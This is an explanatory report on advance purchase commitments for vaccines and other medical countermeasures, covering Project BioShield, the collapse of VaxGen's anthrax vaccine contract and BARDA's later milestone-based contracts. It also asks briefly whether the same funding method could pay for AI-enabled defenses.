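# Buying medical countermeasures in advance, and whether the method could fund AI-enabled defenses

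## Why firms do not build defenses against threats that have not arrived

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antitoxin, diagnostic or device meant for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat or an epidemic, such as an anthrax vaccine or a smallpox drug. Almost nobody buys these products in an ordinary year, so firms rarely develop them on their own. For about two decades, governments and donors have tried to create demand by promising to buy products before they are finished. The United States began doing this on a large scale in 2004 with Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion purchasing program that followed the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Those vaccines have since reached more than 150 million children. Similar promises have paid for vaccines against Ebola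 and Covid-19.

The idea has recently spread to AI-enabled defenses, meaning tools or services that use AI to prevent, detect or withstand harm, such as automated software patching or outbreak detection. A firm considering whether to build one against an attack that has not yet happened faces much the same financial calculation as a firm considering an anthrax vaccine.

### The missing customers

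A company developing a blood-pressure pill can count the patients and estimate what insurers will pay, but most biological threats have no patients to count. *Synthesis of Business Models and Economic and Market Incentives for Vaccines and Therapeutics* (Guyton, McClellan and Li, 2010), a white paper for a US government review, describes products that firms must make "essentially for a single customer, the U.S. government," with perhaps a few foreign sales. Individuals will not pay much for protection against such unlikely threats. When a disease spreads from person to person, each vaccination also protects people who did not pay for it, so some of them will reasonably choose not to buy the vaccine.

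The benefit to society can still be enormous. Glennerster et al. (2023) put expected pandemic losses at over $700 billion a year. In their model, spending $60 billion up front on vaccine factories and supplies, and $5 billion a year after that, would allow 70% of the world to be vaccinated within six months of a new virus appearing. They estimate the net gain at more than $500 billion compared with waiting for the pandemic, but no manufacturer could collect that sum from buyers.

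Large drug companies have mostly stayed out of medical countermeasures because their scientists and factories could be working on products with steady sales. One industry expert told Guyton and colleagues that in this business "opportunity cost is everything." The firms that do enter are mainly small biotechnology companies with fewer alternatives, and many have never taken a product through licensing. Guyton and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry, who have an interest in better terms, but the absence of the large firms is not in dispute.

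### The investment condition

Leaving aside interest and appetite for risk, a firm should invest only if

chance of success × expected margin on success ≥ development cost,

where the margin is revenue minus the cost of making and delivering the product.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly a product for a rare threat does on this test. Development costs $500 million and has a 25% chance of success. An attack has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and the first one would bring the firm a margin of $5 billion. The calculation covers ten years, assumes the product is ready at the start, and ignores discounting. The chance of at least one attack in the decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so a finished product has an expected margin of about $480 million. With a 25% chance of success, the project is worth about $120 million to the firm, against a cost of $500 million.

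To break even, the firm needs an expected margin of $2 billion on success, because a 25% chance of $2 billion is worth $500 million. Sales in a possible attack supply $480 million of the $2 billion. A buyer could cover the rest by promising a margin of about $1.5 billion on success, whether or not an attack comes. Discounting would make the required promise larger, since the firm spends its money years before it earns any return.

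Barberio, Becraft and colleagues (2022) make a similar calculation for a smaller, more frequent threat in *Accelerating vaccine innovation for emerging infectious diseases via parallel discovery*. They assume a vaccine that costs $200 million to develop and has a 25% chance of success. Each year there is a 10% chance of an outbreak, in which the firm would sell 10 million doses at $20 each. Over 20 years, the firm's expected revenue is $100 million, which is half the development cost, even before counting the cost of making the doses.

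For a threat as large as a global pandemic, with a 1% yearly chance of occurring and a billion doses sold if it does, the expected revenue from one candidate rises to $1 billion, five times its $200 million cost. (Barberio and colleagues call this case a deficit, but that is true only against the $2 billion cost of a portfolio of ten candidates.) Even so, there is an 82% chance that no pandemic occurs in the 20 years and investors lose everything.

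Investing in many vaccines at once does not make the investment profitable. When Barberio and colleagues simulated a fund holding 120 messenger-RNA vaccine candidates against 11 diseases, it lost 6% a year on average and had a net present value of minus $9.5 billion. Larger portfolios and better odds of success made little difference. The price per dose mattered most. The simulation assumed $20, and in slides about it Lo (2022), one of the co-authors, reported that the average annual return stops being negative at about $69. The simulated fund still prevented an average of 31 epidemics over two decades.

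### What happens to the price in an emergency

The $5 billion margin in the invented example assumes that the firm can charge its price when the attack comes. The anthrax letters of 2001 gave firms reason to doubt this. Bayer, a German company, held the patent on Cipro, the first antibiotic approved specifically for anthrax. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate* (2001) reported that the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened that October to break the patent. The law firm Reed Smith (2001) quotes him telling a congressional hearing on October 23, "The price is the question, not the supply." Canada had already overridden the patent on October 19 and ordered a million generic tablets. It reversed the decision four days later, after Bayer gave it 200,000 free tablets and promised more at $1.30 each.

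On October 24 the US Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2001), announced that it would buy 100 million tablets from Bayer at 95 cents each. It had been paying $1.77, which was already a discounted price. The size of the order may explain some of the 46% cut, and Bayer could also sell the drug to ordinary patients. A company with an anthrax-only drug would have had no other market in which to recover its costs. If the firm in the invented example expects the government to halve its margin in an emergency, its expected return falls from $120 million to $60 million, and the promise it needs rises to nearly $1.8 billion.

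Economists call this a hold-up problem: one side spends money it cannot get back, and the other side then bargains as if that money did not count. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models it with a firm that builds a vaccine factory and then negotiates with a donor that buys for a poor country. Let *c* be the cost of producing a dose, *κ* the cost of the factory capacity behind it, and *β* the firm's share of the gains from trade. The firm bears all of *κ* but collects only the fraction *β* of the gains, so it stops adding capacity when the last dose is worth *c* + *κ*/*β* to the donor. It builds less capacity as *β* falls, and almost none as *β* nears zero. If the donor and firm were one organization, they would add capacity until the last dose was worth only *c* + *κ*. Suppose production and capacity each cost $1 a dose and the firm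 gets half the gains. Doses that cost $2 in total and are worth between $2 and $3 to the donor then never get made.

The buyer can solve this problem by promising the money before the firm builds, provided it cannot take the promise back. In the model, the donor locks the money in an escrow account and cannot use it for anything else. If the donor could still spend the money elsewhere, it would treat every dollar paid to the firm as a loss and bargain just as hard as before, so the promise would not increase the firm's incentive to build.

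### Paying for work and paying for results

Funders have two broad ways to close the gap. Push funding pays for research and development whether or not a usable product results. Pull funding is promised in advance and paid only when the result is delivered. The best-known pull contract is the advance purchase agreement, in which a buyer agrees to buy from a named supplier a set quantity of a product that is not yet finished or licensed. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidize any product that meets a published specification, from any supplier. Milestone payments, which a funder makes when a firm completes a defined step in development, fall between push and pull, though the Center for Global Development, the think tank that helped develop the AMC, counts them as pull.

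| Form of funding | What the funder pays for | Who loses if development fails | Who loses if the threat never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push funding | Research and development work | The funder | The firm, which has a product and no buyer |
| Milestone payment | A completed step in development | The funder for steps completed, the firm for the rest | The firm, unless a purchase contract follows |
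| Advance purchase agreement | A set quantity from one supplier | The firm, unless the buyer pays something before delivery | The buyer, which owns doses it may never use |
| AMC | Any product that meets the specification | The firm | The firm, if payment depends on users placing orders |

The last cell in the table matters for rare threats. In the advance market commitment (AMC) that Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed in 2004, donors add a subsidy to the price of each early dose, but only when a country chooses to buy and pays a small share. That works for a childhood vaccine, which health services need every year. No country places routine orders for a botulism antitoxin, so even with a subsidy per order, the firm would have to wait for an attack to make sales. For such products, somebody has to promise to buy a stock outright.

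Push and pull funding can cost a funder the same on average. In the invented example, the funder could grant the missing $380 million, or promise $1.5 billion for a success and pay it one time in four, which also averages about $380 million. But with pull funding the funder needs to know less about the project's odds, because the firm acts on its own estimate. Suppose the firm privately puts its chance of success at 10%. With the promise in place, a success is worth $2 billion to the firm, so the project is worth $200 million, and the firm will not spend $500 million on it. It would still accept a grant that covered the whole cost.

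The drawback of pull funding is that the firm has to find the money until it is paid. Clancy, Esche and colleagues point out in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (2026) that when payment comes years after the spending, only firms with patient investors can take part. This is a problem in biodefense, where the small companies most willing to enter are also the least able to wait. Kremer and his co-authors themselves treat pull funding as a supplement to push funding.

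### Products far from completion and products nearly ready

How well a buyer's promise works also depends on how much work remains when it is made. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) distinguishes technologically distant products, which still need most of their research, from technologically close ones, which mainly need a factory. The obvious contract is a fixed fund that pays a subsidy on each dose until the money runs out, and its effects differ greatly between the two cases.

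Kremer and colleagues proved that when a product is close to ready and has a single supplier, a fixed fund paid out as the product sells gives the firm no reason to build a larger factory. A firm with a small plant collects the same total as a firm with a large one. It collects more slowly, but the money left in escrow earns interest, so the firm loses nothing by the delay. The remedy is to tie the money to capacity, so that a firm that commits to supply a tenth of the target can claim a tenth of the fund.

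The same crude fund can work for a distant product, because the main question is whether the firm starts at all, and that depends on the total at stake. The fund must equal the research cost that ordinary profits would not cover, divided by the firm's bargaining share *β*. If the firm in the invented example kept only half of the fund in later bargaining, the fund would have to be $3 billion to give it a $1.5 billion margin.

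The further off a threat is, however, the harder it is to specify the product in advance. A useless product may meet every term of a contract written ten years ahead. Kremer and colleagues would ask the recipient country for a small copayment, which would give it a "kill switch", since a country will not pay even a few cents for a useless vaccine. They would not give the donor this power, because the donor and the firm could both gain by approving a useless product and splitting the committed money.

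When the government buys an antitoxin for a stockpile, nobody takes it yet, so no user can turn it down. The evidence that it works may also come from animals, because the US Animal Rule lets regulators approve a drug on such evidence when human trials would be unethical or impossible. The product profile, the written specification that a product must meet to qualify for payment, therefore matters much more.

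A buyer can save money by committing to a product that is still far from market. A firm close to market knows its production costs and the buyer does not, so the buyer will probably overpay. Early in development neither side knows the costs, and the saving can outweigh the extra research spending. Kremer, Levin and Snyder argue that a more distant target might bring larger benefits, but they expect politicians to prefer close ones, because firms with nearly finished products lobby harder and a distant success may come after the politician has left office. All three advised on the pneumococcal commitment, and their model is theoretical, with one donor and one firm reaching a single efficient bargain. Its warning about fixed funds is still useful, because the flaw does not show in the total amount announced.

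### Four questions for any purchase promise

Someone must decide which threats justify buying defenses in advance. Under BioShield, the US Department of Homeland Security must issue a material threat determination, a formal finding that an agent threatens national security, before any purchase. It had issued 13 by 2010. Firms have an incentive to lobby for recognition of the threats their own products address.

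A purchase promise has to specify what counts as delivery. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness" with a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The vague goal is good enough for a research grant, but in a purchase promise it would let the buyer claim that the firm had fallen short and refuse to pay, and a court would struggle to rule otherwise. Clancy and colleagues give AI safety as an example of a goal that nobody can yet specify well enough. A policymaker may be sure that AI systems pose risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one.

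Maintaining a defense costs money even when no threat arrives, because doses expire and factories need staff. Under the 2001 Cipro deal, Bayer agreed to rotate the government's tablets so that they stayed fresh, a service that HHS valued at an extra 30%. Bayer could do that because it had other customers for the drug. When the government is the only buyer, it pays for every replacement, and a supplier with no repeat order has little reason to keep its production line open.

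A firm relying on a government's promise to buy has to consider whether later governments will keep it. Congress set aside BioShield's money, the Special Reserve Fund, for ten years, which is about as firm as an American budget promise gets. But in fiscal years 2009 and 2010, according to Guyton and colleagues, about $1 billion of the $5.6 billion went elsewhere: $580 million to advanced development, $304 million to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and $137 million to pandemic influenza. Much of that still paid for work on countermeasures, but as push funding, and it left less money for buying finished products. One of the people they interviewed complained of "the government reserving the right to change its mind." The fund was due to expire in fiscal 2013 and Congress had announced no plan to renew it, though a development program begun in 2010 could easily take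 ten years.

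## Project BioShield and the failed anthrax vaccine contract, 2004–2006

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores sickened 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. The country already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, now called BioThrax, but it required six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged the vaccine safe and effective but "far from optimal."

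The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal research agency, wanted a replacement that worked in three doses or fewer. The best prospect was a vaccine made from a single anthrax protein, called recombinant protective antigen (rPA), which had protected animals with fewer doses than BioThrax. In 2002 and 2003 NIAID hired VaxGen, of California, and Avecia, of Manchester, England, to develop it and reimbursed their costs. This was push funding, with no promise that anyone would buy the finished vaccine.

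President George W. Bush proposed such a promise in his State of the Union address in January 2003 and asked for $6 billion. In October 2003, before it had settled the rules for spending the money, Congress appropriated $5.593 billion for countermeasure purchases over ten years. The Project BioShield Act, which Bush signed on July 21, 2004, turned that sum into the Special Reserve Fund. The Act also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permit the use of unlicensed products in an emergency, so the government could stockpile a vaccine before it was licensed.

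### What the ten-year fund was for

Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, so companies have reason to doubt a promise to buy something years later. *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec, 2013) lists what companies wanted to know before entering this market, including whether Congress would reliably provide the funds and whether the government would be a committed long-term customer.

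Congress can address this worry with an advance appropriation, which provides the money years before the government needs it. HHS could commit up to $890 million in fiscal year 2004 and up to $3.418 billion in total by the end of fiscal 2008. The other $2.175 billion became available in fiscal 2009, and any uncommitted money stayed in the fund until the end of fiscal 2013. Congress restricted the fund to purchases, so HHS could not use it for development grants or the cost of running the program.

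### From a threat to a contract

A purchase had to pass through several offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007), a briefing for Congress, sets out the sequence:

1. The Department of Homeland Security consults 30 to 40 experts about an agent, and its secretary decides whether to issue a material threat determination.
2. HHS estimates what an attack would do to public health. It then decides whether an effective countermeasure already exists and, if none does, whether to buy one through BioShield.
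3. The secretaries of the two departments jointly recommend the purchase to the president.
4. The White House approves or rejects it. The president delegated this decision to the director of the Office of Management and Budget.
5. HHS invites bids, or approaches a single supplier, and signs a contract for a set quantity at a set price.

A material threat determination does not rank threats or oblige the government to buy anything. Homeland Security completed its first four, for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiological or nuclear agents, before the Act passed or shortly afterwards. It issued the next nine only in September 2006. Every BioShield contract that HHS had signed by June 2007 was for one of the first four threats.

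Before signing a contract, the HHS secretary also had to determine that there was enough clinical or research data to "support a reasonable conclusion" that the product would qualify for a license within eight years. HHS could therefore contract for a vaccine that had barely entered human trials. It could also accept doses into the stockpile before the FDA had licensed them, if the evidence supported their use in an emergency. Critics objected that most drugs that start the approval process fail, so the government might buy products that never win approval (Congressional Research Service, 2011). As a partial safeguard, HHS could agree to a lower price for unapproved doses. Congress has since extended the eight-year limit to ten years.

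The Act originally allowed HHS to pay a company only when it delivered a substantial part of the order. If the product missed its specification or its deadline, HHS could cancel without paying. The company therefore bore the whole risk that the product would fail.

### The VaxGen contract

HHS asked for bids on an rPA vaccine in March 2004, four months before Bush signed the Act, and four manufacturers responded. On November 4, 2004, it awarded the first BioShield contract to VaxGen, for 75 million doses at $11.70 each, or $877.5 million in total. That was enough to give 25 million people three doses each. VaxGen said the price was low because the government had already paid for much of the development, according to the trade publication BioWorld. The first 25 million doses, which would have brought VaxGen $292.5 million, were due within two years.

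VaxGen was a small company that had never brought a product to market. Its founders set it up in 1995 to complete an HIV vaccine, and it moved into biodefense in 2002. In August 2004, three months before the award, Nasdaq stopped trading its shares because the company had missed deadlines for its financial reports and withdrawn its accounts for the previous three years.

The vaccine was also at an early stage. VaxGen was at least a year from completing phase 2 trials, which establish the dose and gather further evidence on safety. The company had not finished the stability tests that NIAID required under its first development contract. These tests matter for a stockpile because the vaccine has to stay potent through years of storage.

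The rPA protein reacted with aluminum hydroxide, the adjuvant used to strengthen the immune response to the vaccine. VaxGen changed the formula and planned a new phase 2 trial. In May 2006 HHS moved the first delivery back two years, to November 2008, but also required additional studies before it would accept any doses. VaxGen asked HHS to consider options for covering the extra work, including raising the value of the contract.

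On November 3, 2006, the FDA ordered VaxGen to postpone the trial, because the vaccine might lose potency during the study and make the results hard to interpret. HHS had required the trial to start by December 18. According to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006), VaxGen took new stability data to the FDA on December 13, but the agency found them insufficient. HHS terminated the contract on December 19.

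VaxGen stopped developing the vaccine and went from 216 employees at the end of 2006 to 28 a year later. In a settlement in April 2007, NIAID paid the company $11.0 million, mostly for unpaid bills from 2006 and the cost of layoffs. HHS agreed to record that it had ended the contract for the government's convenience, not because VaxGen had defaulted. Kadlec reports that HHS paid only $1.5 million under the $877.5 million contract itself.

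### Two years without a payment

VaxGen's *Form 10-K* for 2007, its annual report to US regulators, shows how the company paid for its work while it waited. Its largest source of money was Celltrion, a South Korean manufacturer in which it had acquired a stake in 2002 in return for the use of VaxGen's technology. The 2005 figures for spending and cash use include Celltrion's operations for the first half of the year.

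| $ million | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from research contracts and grants | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Spending on research and development | 64.2 | 49.0 |
| Cash used in operations | 46.1 | 70.5 |
| Payment for delivered vaccine | 0 | 0 |
| VaxGen's own notes and new shares, after costs | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| Agreed sales of Celltrion shares, before costs | 15.1 | 130.3 |
| Cash and investments at year end | 17.0 | 97.7 |

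VaxGen's research revenue fell by more than half in 2006. The company had been working under two NIAID contracts, worth $20.9 million and $80.3 million, which covered its costs and paid a fee. During 2006 it shifted its work to the $877.5 million purchase contract, which paid nothing until delivery. *Project Bioshield* (2007), an investigation by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that NIAID's development funding had largely stopped once HHS awarded the purchase contract. HHS denied this, but the fall in VaxGen's revenue fits GAO's account.

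VaxGen began 2006 with $17.0 million, enough for less than three months at the rate it spent cash that year. In February it raised $25.2 million by selling new shares at $7.70 each, when the market price was $9.20. Together, these sums would have lasted about seven months. BioWorld reported that the company expected its money to last through September. VaxGen also sold nearly all its shares in Celltrion, an unrelated investment, for $130.3 million, most of them in June. Without the Celltrion investment, it would probably have run out of money before the FDA halted its trial.

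Even the Celltrion money would probably not have been enough. At its 2006 rate of spending, the $97.7 million VaxGen held at the end of that year would have lasted until about May 2008. The first delivery was due six months later, and the company still had to pay for the extra studies and large-scale production. To raise more, it would have had to persuade investors that the vaccine would work, because the contract was worth nothing to them if it failed. People in the industry call the period between a BioShield award and the first payment the "valley of death."

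The Act let HHS advance up to 10% of a contract's value if the secretary considered this necessary, and the company had to repay the money if it failed to deliver. For VaxGen the maximum was $87.75 million, more than all the cash it used in 2006. GAO found that VaxGen had asked for an advance and that HHS had not granted one. HHS later pointed out that it had no power to make milestone payments until Congress authorized them in December 2006, but this does not explain why it did not grant an advance.

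### Competing explanations

GAO's investigators asked both sides how likely success had looked when they signed the contract. One HHS official estimated 80 to 90 percent, while a key VaxGen official estimated 10 to 15 percent. VaxGen's figure may partly reflect hindsight, since GAO conducted its review after the contract had failed and a low estimate made the failure look less like the company's fault. If the estimate was sincere, the contract's expected revenue was only $88 million to $132 million, before the cost of making any doses. VaxGen used about $117 million in cash across all its projects in 2005 and 2006 and still had no vaccine.

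Under the investment condition, VaxGen should have turned the contract down. Its officials told GAO that they were counting on HHS to be flexible about the deadline. The company also had few other prospects and little to lose by signing. This weakens one of the main arguments for pull funding, that a buyer need not judge a project's odds because firms with poor projects will stay away. A small company with little to lose may sign anyway and hope to renegotiate.

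#### A weak company

VaxGen's officials admitted that they lacked in-house experts on stability and formulation. They said the staff had peaked at 120, but the company's annual report listed 216. GAO did not explain the difference. One senior official described the loss of staff as "massive", and the chief scientific officer left during the phase 2 work. NIAID convened a panel of outside experts on the stability problem. Its officials say they then offered to pay for experts to work with VaxGen and the company declined. VaxGen says NIAID refused to fund the work the panel recommended.

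Industry experts told GAO that delivering 75 million finished doses in two years, starting just after phase 1 trials, would have been nearly impossible for any company, even a larger one that could have put a whole department onto the problem. HHS had also chosen VaxGen over three other bidders knowing that VaxGen had no licensed product, and had relied partly on the bidders' own projections. VaxGen projected that its vaccine would succeed on schedule, and companies that answered an earlier request for information had described the timetable as achievable, but companies that want a contract have an incentive to be optimistic.

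#### Shifting requirements

The contract described emergency use of the vaccine as research, which would require written consent from each recipient. In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on the new emergency route that the BioShield Act had created. This route made it easier to vaccinate millions of people quickly, so the FDA could ask for more evidence beforehand. NIAID told GAO that it had originally assumed a BioShield product would be about 30 percent of the way to a license, but that the guidance described one 85 to 90 percent of the way there.

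HHS replied that nobody can know every regulatory requirement at the start of an eight-year development program, and that VaxGen did not ask the FDA what data it needed until December 2005. GAO accepted the general point but argued that HHS should then have recognized how changing requirements would affect a contract with a fixed price and a two-year deadline. That seems right, but the additional requirements mainly explain why the work became more expensive. The FDA stopped the trial because it doubted the vaccine's stability, and it would have had those doubts under the old rules too.

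#### Lobbying by the rival supplier

GAO found that HHS's decision to buy 10 million doses of BioThrax, made by Emergent BioSolutions, as a stopgap in 2005 and 2006 hurt VaxGen's prospects. The FDA told VaxGen in January 2006 that an unlicensed rPA vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax had run out. VaxGen concluded that it had to meet a higher standard. HHS denied that the standard had changed but agreed that the government had become less likely to use the new vaccine. Some accounts also blame Emergent for lobbying against a competitor that threatened its position as the only supplier. GAO interviewed officials at both companies and did not list lobbying among the causes it identified.

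Lobbying might help explain the BioThrax purchases, but it cannot explain why the rPA vaccine was unstable. A government worried about anthrax also had an obvious reason to buy the only licensed vaccine.

#### The design of the contract

GAO put much of the blame on HHS for awarding the contract too early and on the wrong terms. A fixed price suits work whose costs both sides can estimate. Vaccine development often runs into stability and formulation problems, and under this contract VaxGen had to pay to solve them. HHS defended the award by citing the urgency after the 2001 attacks and a review by its own inspector general, which had found that the award complied with the Act. GAO answered that it had never questioned the award's legality, and that three years had passed between the attacks and the award. According to Government Executive's *Vaccine problems, plans scrutinized during Senate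 hearing* (2007), HHS acknowledged at an October 2007 hearing that its expectations of VaxGen had been unrealistic.

The two-year deadline is the hardest part of the contract to defend. In 2004, HHS had no formal scale for judging how mature a product was. When it later applied one, the vaccine received a rating that, according to industry experts, usually means a candidate is five to eight years from completion and has about a 30% chance of success. A vaccine at that stage could reasonably meet the Act's eight-year condition but had almost no chance of meeting a two-year deadline.

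The stability problem was the immediate cause of the failure, and the contract left VaxGen too little time and money to solve it. A better contract would have improved the odds, but success would still have been unlikely, since such projects have a 30% chance of succeeding. The other safeguard was to support several candidates at once, as NIAID had done by also funding Avecia. HHS continued that research but signed a purchase contract with only one company.

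The government lost little money on the purchase contract because it did not pay for the undelivered vaccine. But three years after the award it still had no new anthrax vaccine, and industry experts told GAO that companies now doubted whether the government could define what it wanted to buy.

### What became of the fund

VaxGen's failure also left the Special Reserve Fund with far more money than HHS was spending. By June 2007 HHS had awarded ten BioShield contracts worth $2.331 billion, or $1.454 billion without VaxGen's. About $4.06 billion was still available for the years to 2013. All the completed contracts were for products that needed no further development, and HHS had bought those products without competitive bidding. Suppliers had not yet delivered anything under the five contracts for unfinished products.

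From 2009, Congress began moving the unspent money elsewhere. The $1 billion that it took in the first two years was less than half of the eventual total. In *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), the Congressional Research Service added up every rescission, meaning a cancellation of money already voted, and every transfer to another use:

| Use of the money | Fiscal years | $ million |
|---|---|---|
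| Rescinded in general budget cuts | 2004, 2005 | 25 |
| Pandemic influenza preparedness | 2009 | 137 |
| Basic research at NIAID | 2010 | 304 |
| Advanced development of countermeasures | 2009–2013 | 1,825 |
| Total | | 2,291 |

Congress had removed 41% of Project BioShield's original $5.593 billion. HHS committed the remaining $3.3 billion or so to 12 countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, nerve agents, and radiological and nuclear threats. That was about $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million Congress had planned.

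There was a good case for the transfers. Four-fifths of the money went to late-stage development, the kind of work VaxGen had been unable to finance, and a large purchasing fund is of little use without finished products to buy. Congress also took only money that HHS had not yet committed to a contract. The transfers began in fiscal 2009, more than a year after VaxGen's contract ended, so they did not cause its shortage of cash.

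But a company usually has to invest for years before it is ready to sign a purchase contract. In 2008, a company with an early plague drug could see billions of dollars in the fund that HHS might one day spend on its product. By 2013 Congress had moved much of that money, and the company had no contract to enforce. The advance appropriation protected firms that already had contracts much better than it protected those still deciding whether to start.

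When the ten years ended, Congress switched from a long-term fund to annual budgets. It authorized up to $2.8 billion for the five years from 2014, or $560 million a year, but an authorization only permits later spending. For 2014, Congress provided $255 million.

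## BARDA: paying during development and keeping the stockpile supplied

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act became law on December 19, 2006, the day HHS ended VaxGen's contract. Congress wrote it partly in response to problems with BioShield's purchases. The Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency within HHS that pays companies to take products through late-stage development. BARDA also took over BioShield's purchases, and the Act let HHS pay BioShield contractors for progress before delivery.

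### Payments before delivery

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2007 that BioShield's original promise protected a company against having no buyer but not against failure in testing. The 2006 Act let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value in milestone payments, for example when a company finishes a trial. The company keeps these payments if the product later fails, whereas it had to repay the 10% advance allowed under the 2004 Act.

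Under the new rule, HHS could have paid VaxGen up to $439 million before delivery, more than three times the cash the company used in 2005 and 2006. The money would have given the company more time to work on the vaccine's stability. If the vaccine had still failed, taxpayers would have lost far more than the $1.5 million that HHS actually paid under the contract.

Milestone payments affect who bears the loss when a product fails more than they affect the buyer's average cost. The hypothetical product costs $500 million to develop and has a 25% chance of success. Without milestone payments, the buyer has to promise a margin of about $1.5 billion on success. If the buyer instead pays $200 million for steps that the firm will complete even if the product fails, the firm has $300 million of its own at stake and needs a promised margin of about $720 million. The buyer's average cost is about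 $380 million either way, but the firm has to raise $200 million less from investors, and the buyer loses $200 million if the product fails.

Milestone payments also make the contract less effective at deterring poor projects. A firm that privately puts its chance of success at 10% would expect to lose $300 million on this contract without these payments but only $180 million with them. HHS therefore has to judge the science itself, as it would before awarding a research grant.

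BARDA also pays for development under separate contracts, and many BioShield products have received this funding too. It runs a network of laboratories that can test products against dangerous agents, and it lends companies specialists in statistics and clinical trials. A small company like VaxGen would struggle to assemble these resources on its own.

### Evidence from animals, and emergency use

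Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to inhaled anthrax, and natural cases are too rare for a trial, so anthrax products depend on the Animal Rule, which the FDA adopted in 2002. The FDA sets four conditions for accepting animal evidence of efficacy:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one species, or in a single species that researchers have studied well enough to predict the human response.
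3. The benefit in animals matches the benefit that doctors want for patients, usually survival.
4. Data on how the product behaves in animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The company must still test the product's safety in people. For a vaccine, researchers can measure the antibody levels at which animals survive exposure, then check whether vaccinated volunteers reach similar levels. Emergent BioSolutions notes that the evidence that BioThrax works when given after anthrax exposure comes solely from animal studies. Nobody will know how well those studies predict human survival until an attack exposes many people.

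The animal studies also need funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is paying scientists to develop animal models for the Nipah and Lassa viruses, partly so that companies can use them under the Animal Rule. This push funding helps every company working on those diseases.

An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires less evidence than approval and is temporary. Once the government has declared an emergency or a serious potential for one, the FDA can allow an unapproved product if the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. Companies and agencies can send their data beforehand in a "pre-EUA" package so that the FDA can decide quickly in a crisis.

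HHS can spend BioShield money on unapproved products that the FDA could authorize in this way, but the Strategic National Stockpile generally cannot use its own yearly funds to buy a product until the FDA approves it. Approval therefore moves the cost from BioShield's budget to the stockpile's.

### From BioThrax to CYFENDUS

HHS had sought an improved anthrax vaccine from VaxGen but eventually got one from Emergent, the maker of the old vaccine, BioThrax. The new vaccine, CYFENDUS (called AV7909 during development), is BioThrax with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Along with antibiotics, people exposed to anthrax need two doses of CYFENDUS, compared with three of BioThrax.

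For most countermeasures, NIH funds the early research, BARDA pays for late-stage trials and manufacturing, and the stockpile's budget takes over after approval. CYFENDUS roughly followed this path, although the stages overlapped. NIH supplied early safety and immune-response data from a phase 1 trial comparing liquid and freeze-dried versions and a phase 2 trial of different doses. BARDA was already paying for small pieces of work by 2011. HHS's *Licensed anthrax vaccine undergoes temperature studies* (2011) describes a one-year, $500,000 contract to test how well BioThrax and AV7909 kept when frozen. BARDA could extend it to three years and $2.7 million if Emergent met performance milestones.

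Emergent's annual report for 2025 describes a 2016 contract with BARDA that combined development with purchase. BARDA gave the company five years to develop the vaccine and deliver 2 million doses, later raised to 3 million. BARDA also had the option to buy between 7.5 million and 50 million more. In 2019 Emergent enrolled 3,850 people in a phase 3 trial of safety, immune response and consistency between batches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent the FDA a pre-emergency use authorization (pre-EUA) package, and BARDA made its first optional purchase in July 2019, before the trial had finished. It bought more in 2020 and 2021. The FDA approved the vaccine in July 2023, four years after BARDA's first optional purchase.

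VaxGen had two years to deliver 25 million doses of a vaccine that had barely entered human trials. Emergent had five years to deliver 3 million, and BARDA paid for development. The contract doesn't fully explain Emergent's better result, because Emergent was improving a vaccine it already made and sold to the government in large quantities, whereas VaxGen had no licensed product and no sales.

The newer contract also gave the company less certainty about demand. In 2004 HHS had promised to buy all 75 million doses if VaxGen succeeded, so the government took the market risk and the company took the development risk. By 2016 the government was carrying most of the development risk, but BARDA committed to buy only 3 million of a possible 53 million doses. The rest were options, which required the company to sell if asked but did not require BARDA to buy.

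In fiscal 2026, the cost of replacing CYFENDUS doses moves to the stockpile's own budget. Emergent signed about $80 million of orders for the vaccine in 2024 and $30 million in 2025. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of HHS that contains both BARDA and the stockpile. Its five-year spending estimate, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), assumes $30 million a year for the vaccine through 2029. ASPR had previously estimated the cost of holding as many doses as its planners wanted, but it lowered the estimate because Congress had never provided that much money.

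If CYFENDUS costs about as much as BioThrax did in 2021, a little over $30 a dose, $30 million buys just under a million doses. That is enough for almost 500,000 people, whereas the VaxGen contract was meant to cover 25 million.

### ASPR's count of its results

ASPR has published inconsistent totals for BioShield. Its *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) reports that the agency had supported 39 products with more than $12 billion of BioShield funding. Its current Project BioShield page lists 29 projects, 23 products added to the stockpile and 25 that the FDA has licensed or approved.

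In 2024 ASPR said that three of the 39 products were already approved when HHS bought them in 2004 and 2005, and that 22 others had been approved since, which makes 25. Another six were in late-stage development, and two were available under a different regulatory mechanism. ASPR did not describe the remaining six, which presumably include VaxGen's vaccine.

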